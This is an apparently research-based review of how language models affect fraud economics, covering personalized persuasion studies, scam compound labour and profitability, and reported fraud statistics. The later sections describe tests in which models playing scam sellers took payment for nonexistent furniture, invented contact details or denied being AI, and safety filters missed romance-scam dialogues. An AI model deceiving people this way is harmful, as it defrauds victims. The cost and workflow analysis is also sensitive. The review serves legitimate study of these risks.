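In the German phishing experiment, individually tailored emails got about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones, but their subjects may also have been more attractive. Researchers in marketing and political science have tested tailoring (called microtargeting in politics) more directly, by having a model argue the same case with and without information about the reader. Most participants rated messages or reported opinions, so the results are better evidence about persuasion in general than about fraud.

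### Experiments that found a gain

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, fitted messages to readers' personalities. Most of their tests compared a message that suited the reader with one written for a different personality. Only their last study compared tailored messages with generic ones. For that study, they invited back 297 people whose personality scores they already had, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an advertisement for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers. It tailored both to the one of three traits on which that person was furthest from average, for example low conscientiousness.

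When the researchers counted only the first advertisement each person saw, the tailored one for Rome scored 0.43 points higher than the generic one on a seven-point scale of effectiveness, and people said they would pay $117 more for the trip. The price difference shrank to $58 when the researchers compared each person's answers to both versions. Tailoring the sneaker advertisements produced no clear gain on either measure. The generic versions were a weak comparison because they came from a one-line request for a short advertisement.

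Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, used language models to rewrite real political advertisements from Facebook in two versions, one for people who are open to new experiences and one for people who prefer the familiar. About 800 people in the UK each rated ten of ChatGPT's versions. Ratings fell by 0.03 points on a five-point scale for every standard deviation of mismatch between the advertisement and the reader's personality. The effect was even smaller with versions by the older GPT-3 and could have been due to chance.

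Simchon and colleagues point out that small effects add up across a large audience. They calculated that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would push about 2,500 more people in every 100,000 past the midpoint of the scale. But they had no neutral version for comparison, so the difference may simply reflect poor matches putting people off.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a social or political question for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers measured how far participants moved toward their opponent's side. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with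 a human opponent who lacked the details.

That figure combines GPT-4's advantage over a person with the advantage of having the details. Without the details, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a human's, although that difference could easily be chance. The details themselves raised GPT-4's odds by a factor of 1.81/1.22, or about 49%. Salvi and colleagues first reported this gain as statistically significant because of a calculation error. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gave a likely range of −3% to +128%. With only 150 people in each of the two GPT-4 groups, the experiment was too small to settle whether the details helped.

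Other researchers have misread the 81% figure. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared a month after the correction, describes it as the gain over a persuader without personal data and cites it as part of a consensus that personalization is decisive.

### Larger experiments that found little or none

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports a much larger test, with 8,587 Americans. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had written on one of four political issues. Some messages used between one and nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion, occupation and party. Others used no facts about the reader, or wrong ones.

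Averaged over the four issues, the generic messages moved opinion by 6.2 percentage points, the tailored ones by 4.8 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.1. The gap between the generic and tailored messages could be due to chance, but there is no sign that tailoring helped. Tailoring a message to nine facts about a person worked no better than tailoring it to one.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from two experiments with about 3,700 Americans in total, one on immigration and one on schools. GPT-4 wrote either a generic message or one based on the reader's demographics and political views. Both kinds moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear difference between them. The experiments could reliably detect a difference of about two points, so they don't rule out a smaller gain from personalization.

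It took a very large experiment to detect an effect of personalization. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. They gave the model the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it, trained models on past conversations that included such information, or used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. The last two methods also used nine demographic and political details. On average, personal data added 0.43 points (likely range 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. Several other changes made a bigger difference:

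| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Using personal data | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply (small and large open models) | 2.3 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |

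The last row reflects differences in post-training, which shapes how a model responds after it has learned from large amounts of text. Much of the variation in persuasiveness came from how many factual claims the model made. Each extra claim went with a gain of 0.3 points, so two extra claims went with a larger gain than giving the model information about the person.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Participants saw six short appeals from cancer charities and could divide a real ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the appeals and people wrote the rest. Some appeals were written for everyone, and others were tailored to one of 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity.

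In the first experiment, tailoring did not clearly increase donations. In the second, a tailored appeal received 13.7% of the bonus on average and a generic one 11.1%, a relative gain of almost a quarter. The model's tailoring probably doesn't explain this gain, because GPT-4.5's appeals were reused from the first experiment and participants found its tailored and generic versions equally persuasive. The human writers were new, and this time each wrote for people like themselves. The charities also competed for the same ten cents, so a better appeal could take money from other charities without making anyone more generous.

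### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared tailored messages with. On support for NATO, Hackenburg and Margetts's tailored messages moved opinion by 5.6 points, their wrongly tailored ones by 1.0, and their generic one by 8.4. Tailoring would have looked very powerful if they had compared tailored messages only with wrongly tailored ones, as Simchon and colleagues did.

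How much tailoring adds also depends on the quality of the generic message. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 that it was an expert in political persuasion and should choose its arguments, tone and style to be as persuasive as possible. This was a much more demanding request than Matz and colleagues' one line. Generic messages from current models are a strong alternative to tailoring. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

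The kind of personal data may also explain some of the difference. Demographic facts don't reveal much about what someone thinks, and Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have filled the gaps with stereotypes that put people off. Personality may be more useful for selling a holiday, where an advertisement can promise nightlife to one person and museums to another. But when Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT several traits at once in early tests, it wrote one sentence for each trait instead of a message for the whole person, so they used a single trait.

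None of these researchers gave the model someone's private messages, purchases or relationships. Such material might be far more useful than demographics. Hackenburg and Margetts stress in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that they never concluded that personalization was ineffective, and that their result may be a lower bound on what models can do.

### Tailoring in advance and adapting to replies

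A persuader can learn about someone before writing to them or during the conversation. To tailor the first message, the persuader has to find the information beforehand and pay for it even if the person never answers. A persuader who adapts to replies needs no research, because the person explains their doubts and interests in the conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured what prior data adds to a conversation that is already adaptive. Every participant talked to a model that could respond to their objections, whether or not it had their data. This may be why the data added so little, since a model without data on someone's worries can still draw them out with questions.

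The advantage of conversation over a written message was seven or eight times as large as the gain from personal data. Adaptation probably explains some of it, but a conversation also gives the model time to make more claims, and the experiment did not separate the two effects. Argyle and colleagues found that six-turn conversations were no more persuasive than a single generic message, although their study could have detected a gain as large as the one in the UK. The models, issues and instructions differed between the studies, so the benefit of conversation seems to depend on how the model uses it.

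Getting people to talk is a separate problem. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants and doubt that many people would choose to have a long, demanding political discussion with a machine. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) cites researchers' estimates that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, but says that traditional methods currently scale better. Scammers face the same difficulty at first contact, but anyone who replies has at least agreed to talk. Some scam conversations go on for weeks, which gives trust far more time to build than nine minutes.

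### From opinions to payments

The effect of tailoring tends to weaken as the outcome moves from survey answers toward payment, which fraud depends on. In one of Matz and colleagues' stricter tests, 320 people each saw only one version of an iPhone advertisement and one of a political speech. Versions that matched the reader's personality or politics got higher ratings but had no clear effect on how much people said they would spend or donate. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments with charity chatbots in which varying the chatbot's emotional style or personality changed trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

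Despite these reasons to expect less from tailoring in fraud, it could also help more there, because a scammer can use personal details as false proof of identity. A message that names a real coworker and a real project appears to come from someone who knows the recipient. In Francia and colleagues' phishing survey, details of this kind accounted for most of the gain from individual tailoring. The political experiments did not test this use. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 not to mention the personal details it used, as did Argyle and colleagues, so the model could use someone's age or religion only to choose its arguments. The small effects in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to scams that depend on impersonation. They are more relevant to scams that rely on argument, such as a stranger's case for an investment.

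Being free to lie may not help a scammer much in an argument. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. But their participants had nothing to lose by believing a false claim, and the model was not pretending to be anyone they knew.

Another difference is that opinion studies measure the average person, while a mass scam needs only a few unusually willing people. If willingness to pay follows a bell curve and only the top 1 in 20,000 people pay, tailoring that made everyone 0.05 standard deviations more willing would raise the number who pay by about 23%. Most of these experiments would have missed an effect that small. The calculation assumes that tailoring affects the most willing people as much as everyone else, but it could affect them less, since they might have paid anyway.

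### How large a gain repays the cost

If the gain from each payment stays the same, tailoring breaks even at:

**relative gain in conversion needed = cost of tailoring one message / income per message without tailoring**

The hypothetical generic campaign earns two cents per message. Based on the German experiment, researching and writing to each person costs about three cents. The conversion rate would have to rise by 150%, to 1 in 8,000, just to cover that cost.

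Each of the campaign's roughly 1,050 replies is worth about $19, so a scammer who researches only the people who reply can recover the cost with a tiny increase in the share who pay.

| Cost of tailoring for one person | Gain needed if the scammer tailors for everyone | Gain needed if the scammer tailors only for people who reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 cents (writing from data already collected) | 15% | 0.02% |
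| 3 cents (automated research and writing) | 150% | 0.16% |
| $20 (about half an hour of American labor) | 100,000% | 105% |

In the UK experiment, personal data made conversations about 5% more persuasive, adding 0.43 points to an average effect of 9.4. If tailoring raised payments by the same proportion, the campaign would gain two or three victims and about $1,000. Researching all million recipients would cost $30,000, but researching only the 1,050 who reply would cost about $32.

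Even the 80% gain in clicks from the German experiment would not justify researching everyone. If it carried over fully to payments, it would bring in another $16,000, only about half the cost of the research. For a cheap mass scam, the better investment is a model that handles replies, and the victim will supply most of the information it needs.

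## Replacing the scam worker in long conversations

A scam chat about a delivery fee is short, so it costs little whether a person or an AI writes the messages. Romance and investment scams take weeks of daily conversation, often with people who never pay. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) explains that criminals accept this because a personal connection lets them take more money from each victim.

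Wages are only part of the cost of following up. BusinessWorld's *Inside Southeast Asia's scam compounds* (2026) describes a team in which each worker received $800 a month and had to bring in $10,000. If a worker keeps 30 conversations going at once, each costs about $27 a month in pay and has to bring in an average of $333 to meet the target. A month spent on somebody who will never pay therefore wastes $27 in wages and takes up one of the 30 places, which had to bring in about twelve times that amount. Because a first message takes only seconds, the number of conversations the staff could keep up limited these scams far more than the number of people they could write to.

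### Contact, trust and extraction

Gressel and colleagues interviewed low-level workers, five victims and 30 senior insiders, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. They divide romance-baiting into three stages, which they call hook, line and sinker.

In the first stage, workers send "wrong number" texts or approach people on dating sites and social media under false identities. During the first few exchanges, they find out the person's job, city, family background, daily routine and investment experience. The team then drops people who have little money, rarely answer or keep raising doubts, and moves the others to an encrypted messaging app, where the first platform's safeguards don't apply. Herley modelled the same problem of choosing targets, but here the scammer's evidence comes from the conversation.

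In the long second stage, workers send frequent personal messages, usually posing as someone attractive and successful, and bring up investing only gradually. One trafficking survivor had to play a woman in the beauty industry, a job chosen because most men would not ask about the details. Workers keep screening targets during this stage and may stop messaging anyone who shows no attachment after a week or two.

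In the third stage, the senior specialists take over. Their fake investment platform shows early gains, and the victim can often withdraw a little money, which makes larger deposits seem safe. When the victim tries to withdraw more, the scammers invent fees and technical errors. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described systematic hand-overs of this kind.

In the Myanmar division of about 300 people, roughly 260 (87%) worked on the first two stages. The other 40 or so handled extraction, management, money laundering and technology. A model that could only chat and build trust could replace at most those 260 workers. It would also send more victims to the extraction specialists, who would then have to hire help or pick out the richest victims. Other compounds may divide the work differently.

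### What the workers already use models for

Gressel and colleagues began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers mostly used it to translate, polish their drafts and suggest replies based on the chat so far. Fewer than 35% of the insiders described any automation, such as using a model to vary the opening messages or to help one worker answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a model handling the whole trust-building stage alone.

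Other companies build these models into software for running scam conversations. Di Girolamo (2026), in *Deceptive by Design*, examined two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. One translates chats into more than 100 languages and includes a GPT-4 chatbot that helps workers pose as professionals. The other manages conversations on 15 platforms, drafts replies and passes victims from one worker to another, while a companion program sends supervisors reports on the workers. Di Girolamo's evidence came from advertising, job postings and program code, which are good evidence of what the tools could do but not of how much they increased the scammers' revenue.

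A trafficked worker's records give some idea of the volume. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil used software of this kind in a Myanmar compound, where he had four days to make each victim fall in love, according to ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026). He said he chatted with more than 100 people at once on a typical shift. In one month he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries. That is about two people a minute over 14-hour days, so he can't have sent most of them much more than a greeting. At $800 a month, the other team's rate, his labor would have cost 1.6 cents per person.

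### A week with a hidden AI partner

To test whether a model could build trust without human help, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks. Each volunteer texted two strangers for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was a university employee and the other was an agent that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks but kept the relationships to friendship.

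The 22 volunteers who finished trusted the AI partner more than the human one (p = 0.007, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 times in 1,000). On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) did so for the AI and about four (18%) for the human.

The result on trust is fairly strong for such a small group, but the result on compliance is weaker. Every volunteer received both requests, so the strength of the compliance result depends on how many people agreed to both. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. If none of them did, it would do so about 18% of the time. The requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app. The AI had claimed days earlier that it was helping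 a friend improve the productivity app, so some volunteers may have installed it as a favor.

The human partners had six hours of training, while real scam workers have months of practice and may face violence if they fail. Gressel and colleagues therefore think their staff's results probably understate what a syndicate can do. Attention may explain part of the AI's advantage, since volunteers sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. A scammer would still benefit from this, because a model can give every victim the same attention, while Koorimannil had to divide his among a hundred victims.

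Ten of the 32 people who enrolled left before the end, because of the time involved or a lack of interest. A scammer cannot require anyone to chat for 15 minutes a day, so real victims would probably drop out faster. Those who stayed risked nothing by installing a free app. The 46% therefore reflects people doing a small favor for a partner they had come to like, and Gressel and colleagues warn against using it to predict financial losses.

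Some volunteers suspected during the week that one partner was an AI but believed it when it denied this. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified it correctly, compared with the 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The volunteers may also have noticed real differences between the partners but had no reason to act on them until the researchers told them.

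Safety filters from OpenAI, Meta and Google did not correctly identify any romance-baiting dialogues as scams in a test by Gressel and colleagues. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long dialogues covering the first two stages of the scam. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of them, Meta's 2% and Google's 1.6%, but always by mistake. For example, OpenAI's filter classified a friendly joke as harassment. Meta's filter caught 97.6% of dialogues about tax scams, which are full of threats and urgency. The romance dialogues stopped before anyone asked for money, so a filter that checks each message separately had almost nothing to detect.

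### Ten models selling free furniture

Squire tested a much shorter scam, but it used models from 2026 and continued as far as a simulated payment. Each of the ten models held 30 conversations with each of four buyers. The "credulous" buyer needed only a payment address, and the "progressive" one also wanted a delivery date and stable terms. The "cautious" one wanted some reassurance, such as paying half on delivery. The "guarded" one would not pay in advance without some sign that the seller was real and could be found.

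All 1,200 conversations together cost at most $18.12. The 737 payments were spread very unevenly across the models. Each row of the table covers 120 conversations, and five conversations in total reached no clear result.

| Model | Refused | Warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer walked away | Cost per conversation, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
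| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 0 | 104 | 2 | 13 | 0.1 cents |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 0 | 102 | 10 | 8 | 0.4 cents |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 4 | 99 | 4 | 3 | 3.2 cents |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 92 | 1 | 26 | 0.2 cents |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 | 4.1 cents |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 89 | 12 | 17 | 0.3 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 0 | 1.7 cents |
| Muse Spark | 0 | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 | 1.6 cents |
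| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 4 | 25 | 88 | 0 | 2.8 cents |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 cents |

Only Grok refused every time. Opus hardly ever refused, but in most conversations it let the buyer pay on delivery, which protects the buyer just as well. Sonnet and GPT took money from the three easier buyers and let mainly the guarded one pay on delivery. Counting only refusals would have made Opus, Sonnet and GPT look about the same, although buyers lost money to GPT more than three times as often as to Opus.

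In conversations where the seller neither refused nor warned the buyer, the three easier buyers paid 87 to 92% of the time and the guarded buyer paid 21% of the time. Kimi got the guarded buyer to pay in 19 of 30 conversations, mostly by inventing a phone number.

In 472 conversations, the seller treated the exchange as a possible scam in its messages or readable reasoning, and the buyer still lost money in 133 of them. In one of these, Sonnet reasoned that it did "intend to deliver" furniture that did not exist.

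The experiment compares how readily each model plays the seller. Its payment rates don't measure how often real people would pay, and they aren't a fair comparison of the models' skill as sellers. The same model also played the buyer, so a high rate could come from a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer. In one conversation, Muse as the seller warned the buyer about scams, but Muse as the buyer dismissed the warning as an attempt to hijack its instructions, and paid.

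### One payment in 4,700 conversations

On average, a conversation cost 1.5 cents. If each payment brings in $70, the scammer covers the cost of the model when:

**share of conversations that end in payment = $0.015 / $70 = about 1 in 4,700**

For comparison, the next table includes people who spend five minutes on each conversation. A compound worker paid $800 a month for 14-hour days without a day off earns about $2 an hour. Fourteen hours is the midpoint of the 12 to 16 hours reported in Arab News' *Scam centers in southeast Asia are on the rise despite crackdowns* (2025).

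| Who holds the conversation | Cost | Break-even if the victim pays $70 | Break-even if the victim pays $35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, the cheapest model | 0.1 cents | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 35,000 |
| Average of the ten models | 1.5 cents | 1 in 4,700 | 1 in 2,300 |
| GPT, the most expensive model | 4.1 cents | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 850 |
| Compound worker, $2 an hour | 17 cents | 1 in 420 | 1 in 210 |
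| Average American wage | $2.88 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 12 |

The models' cost figures are somewhat high for a chat of this length because they include the cost of running the simulated buyer, which a scammer wouldn't have to pay with a real victim. But real people may take longer to decide than the simulated buyers, who typically paid after three exchanges.

The larger problem is that the calculation covers only the chat. The marketplace may take down the listing, a payment account may be closed with money in it, and some victims will get their money back. Gressel and colleagues report that scammers often pay $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a false profile. If a $70 profile lasted for 100 conversations, it would add 70 cents to the cost of each one, nearly fifty times the cost of the model. The scammer would then need one payment in about 98 conversations. A profile that lasted twice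 as long would almost halve that rate, while a cheaper model would hardly change it.

### Scams by phone

Speech used to be even harder to automate than text, because a caller has to respond at once. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) tested a voice agent built on GPT-4o, with access to a web browser, on five scams, five times each. The researchers played a gullible victim, so the test measured whether the agent could carry out the steps, such as logging in to a bank account and transferring money, but not whether it could persuade anyone.

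The agent succeeded in nine of the 25 calls, or 36%. In many of the failed calls, it misheard something, such as a password. Successful calls cost under 75 cents on average, ranging from 12 cents for stealing cryptocurrency to $2.51 for a bank transfer. These figures exclude failed calls. If failed calls cost as much as successful ones, each successful bank transfer would cost about $12.50, because only one in five bank transfer calls worked. The other four scams would cost 30 to 85 cents per success.

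People could also have made these calls cheaply. The bank transfer scam took about three minutes, which would cost $1.76 at the average American wage and about 10 cents at the compound worker's. At 2024 prices, the compound worker would have cost less per call than the agent for all five scams. These figures don't include the cost of finding someone who answers the phone and believes the caller.

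In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI caller could persuade people to reveal confidential information. They recruited 240 people online to play employees of a fictional company. The caller succeeded with 52% of them overall, with 77% of those who had received no warning about such calls, and with 33% of those who had received the most explicit warning. Each success cost between 50 cents and $1.16. But the information was made up and belonged to a fictional employer, so participants had much less reason to protect it than they would have to protect their own savings.

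### When the worker already costs almost nothing

A rough calculation suggests that trafficked workers could well have been cheaper than models, as insiders said, but may not remain so. Suppose a romance-baiting conversation lasts two months, with 40 exchanges a day. At half a cent per exchange, the average in Squire's experiment, the model would cost $12.

| Who holds the conversation for two months | Cost per victim |
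|---|---|
| Worker paid $800 a month, 30 conversations at once | $53 |
| Worker paid $800 a month, 100 conversations at once | $16 |
| Worker paid $200 a month, 30 conversations at once | $13 |
| Worker paid $200 a month, 100 conversations at once | $4 |
| Most expensive model | $33 |
| Average of the ten models | $12 |
| Cheapest model | 80 cents |

The $200 is realistic, since many payments on the payroll sheets BusinessWorld describes were in the low hundreds. The workers' figures leave out food, housing and guards. The models' figures include the victim's side of the chat, which makes them too high, but leave out the cost of the model rereading a long history before each reply, which makes them too low. A weak, cheap model might also lose victims that a better one would keep.

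Whichever is cheaper, wages are a small part of the business. A worker who meets the $10,000 target receives 8% of it, so a free replacement would add only $800 to the profit, plus the savings on board and guards. New conversations that brought in as much as that worker does could add as much as $10,000. A model is therefore attractive mainly because it can hold many more conversations, including with people a busy worker would have dropped. The extra income depends on finding more viable targets and having enough specialists and bank accounts to take their money.

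AI may also reduce the need for workers who speak the victims' languages. Di Girolamo argues that translation software lets operators recruit workers whatever languages they speak. One insider who knew no English told Gressel and colleagues that ChatGPT now did it all. Yet recruiters still seem to value language skills. In July 2026, the head of the UN's migration agency said gangs were recruiting people who often spoke English very well and had degrees (Deccan Chronicle, *UN Warns of Growing Trafficking Pipeline to Online Scam Centers*, 2026).

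Models would also make an operation harder to raid. Police can find a building full of captive workers, and NPR's *Freed from Cambodia's scam compounds, trafficking victims face a new crisis* (2026) describes raids in Phnom Penh that emptied entire floors of high-rise towers and left thousands of foreign workers stranded. A few specialists with rented computers could work from an ordinary apartment, but they would depend more on their software suppliers. One of the two suppliers Di Girolamo studied shut down in December 2025, saying hackers had compromised its servers. Its monitoring program could switch between more than 20 models and providers, so losing access to any one of them would have mattered less.

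So far, at least some operators have responded to raids by moving their workers instead of replacing them with AI. ABC News reports that satellite images show at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in late 2025. Continued building and recruitment suggest that scammers still need people, but a growing industry could be adding both workers and AI models.

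## What reported fraud shows so far

If cheap tailoring means scammers no longer have to choose between reaching many people and studying a few, fraud records should show four changes. More victims should be people of modest means, because scammers can now afford to approach them individually. Each scam worker should handle more victims, and each operation should take in more money. Scams should also spread into languages that few scam workers speak. In Herley's example, a hundredfold cut in the cost of a failed attack almost tripled the number of victims, so a change of that size should be visible.

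### The official totals

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts just over a million complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Cryptocurrency investment fraud made up $7.2 billion of those losses. The FBI attributes this kind of fraud largely to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use forced labor, so most romance-baiting is probably counted as cryptocurrency investment fraud and not in the much smaller romance category.

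The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, gave Congress its own total in March 2026 in *The Rising Scam Economy*. Consumers reported losing $15.9 billion in 2025, up from $12.5 billion the year before, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The FTC's database combines reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, so adding its total to the FBI's could count some losses twice.

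Both totals are records, but losses were already climbing before scammers had language models. The FBI's figure rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, nearly two and a half times as much. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and the figure took the next three years to double.

Most victims never report fraud, and estimates of how many do vary widely. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) assumes that 14% of losses are reported to the FBI, which would make true losses about seven times the reported figure. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026) says law enforcement agencies believe that only 2% to 6.7% of victims report, and cites an FTC estimate that fraud cost $196 billion in 2024. For older adults alone, the FTC (2025) estimated that year's cost at $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on the method.

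Under-reporting would not distort the trend if the reporting rate stayed the same, but nobody measures that rate every year. A rise in the reporting rate from 14% to 17.6% would produce the FBI's 26% increase without any additional fraud.

### Complaints that mention AI

In 2025 the FBI began to label complaints as AI-related. It counted 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, or 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The label means only that the complaint mentions AI, so the count would include someone who lost money on a fake AI trading program even if people wrote every message, but would miss someone who chatted with a model for two months without suspecting it.

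The second error is probably much more common. A victim might notice a strange voice or a face that moves oddly on a video call, but text that AI has translated or polished looks like any other text. In Gressel and colleagues' study, even the volunteers who suspected that their partner was an AI believed it when it denied this.

The FBI puts AI-related investment losses at $632 million and all investment losses at more than $8 billion. It says the gap shows that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. The gap can't show that, because it would look the same if most of those scams had used no AI.

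The average loss was about $39,900 in AI-related complaints, almost twice the $20,300 in all others. Much of the difference comes from the kinds of scam involved, since investment fraud made up 71% of AI-related losses, compared with 41% of losses overall. Among complaints about the same kind of scam, the difference is less consistent.

| Type of fraud | Complaints that mention AI | Their average loss | Average loss in other complaints |
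|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $145,100 | $116,800 |
| Romance | 626 | $30,400 | $40,400 |
| Tech support | 574 | $33,900 | $44,800 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $27,200 | $24,600 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,100 | $122,500 |

The gap in losses is largest for business email compromise, in which a scammer impersonates an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payment. But with only 135 complaints, a few very big losses could explain it. For romance and tech support scams, the complaints that mention AI involve smaller losses than those that don't. The FBI's breakdown also leaves out about 40% of the AI-related complaints, apparently because they have no crime type.

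beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America estimate that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the FBI's $893 million by 14% gives nearly the same number, so the estimate seems to be the same set of complaints scaled up, with the same weaknesses.

### Losses among people with less money

Neither agency publishes victims' incomes or savings. The closest substitute is the average loss, which should fall if scammers have started to approach poorer people.

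| Type of fraud | Change in complaints, 2024 to 2025 | Change in losses | Average loss in 2024 | Average loss in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | +52% | +32% | $137,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | +16% | +10% | $129,200 | $123,000 |
| Tech support | +33% | +46% | $40,700 | $44,700 |
| Romance | +29% | +38% | $37,500 | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | +87% | +97% | $23,400 | $24,600 |

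Investment fraud fits the prediction best. Complaints rose by half, and the average loss fell by 14%. The average rose from $194,100 to $207,900 for people who gave their age as 60 or over, but fell from about $123,100 to $91,500 for everyone else.

This is weak support. The average investment loss in 2023 was $115,500, so the 2025 figure is a return to an earlier level and may not be the start of a trend. About a fifth of the complaints outside the over-60 group gave no age, so a change in who leaves that question blank could move the average. Someone who can lose $91,500 is also unlikely to have modest means, although victims often borrow.

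In testimony for the FTC, Lois Greisman attributed part of the rise in fraud losses to a sharp increase in the number of people who reported losing $100,000 or more. This is evidence against the view that scammers are mainly adding poorer victims. But scammers could be adding poorer victims while also taking more from rich ones, since a model that saves workers time lets them spend more of it on the rich.

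Reports are also a poor measure of small losses. Someone who loses $70 on furniture that never arrives has little reason to report it to the FBI. The records may be least complete for the victims whom cheap personalization is most likely to add.

### Operations that paid for AI tools

The most widely quoted evidence that AI raises scammers' income comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026) presented Chainalysis's results to a US Senate committee, and Asia Times republished the company's report.

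Most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a blockchain, a public ledger that identifies payers and recipients by wallet addresses instead of names. Chainalysis works out which wallets belong to scams and which to vendors. It counted a scam as linked to AI if the scam's wallets had paid vendors of face-swap software, deepfake tools or language models. These vendors are often Chinese sellers on the messaging app Telegram.

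| | Linked to an AI vendor | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

The link shows that an operation bought something from such a vendor, but not whether it bought a language model or a face-swap program, or how much it used the product. The comparison group also includes AI users, because many scammers pay for AI tools by ordinary means that leave no trace on a blockchain. If AI does raise revenue, their inclusion would make the effect look smaller than it is.

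A more serious problem is that big operations may buy more tools. They have more money, more staff to equip and more wallets in which Chainalysis might spot a payment. Suppose there are 1,000 operations, of which 900 earn $400,000 each and 100 earn $4 million each, and AI tools make no difference to anyone's income. If 2% of the small operations and 40% of the large ones buy from an AI vendor, the buyers earn $2.9 million on average, 4.6 times the $630,000 that the rest earn. That ratio is slightly larger than the one Chainalysis found.

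The company's other comparisons make this explanation more likely. By its figures, scams that bought phishing kits were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. Some phishing kits probably cost less than $500. It is much more likely that tiny scams rarely buy a kit than that such a cheap product multiplies anyone's income by 688.

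Burns Koven reads the number of transfers as a sign that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once, and the higher revenue as a sign that it makes the larger scams more persuasive. The figures give little support for the second point. Daily revenue divided by daily transfers is about $138 for the linked operations and $133 for the others. This is rough, because it divides a median by an average, but it suggests that linked operations received many more payments of about the same size. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* goes further, describing the same operation "reaching more people and converting more of them". But Chainalysis compared different operations, and its figures contain no conversion rate because it did not count the people who were approached and paid nothing.

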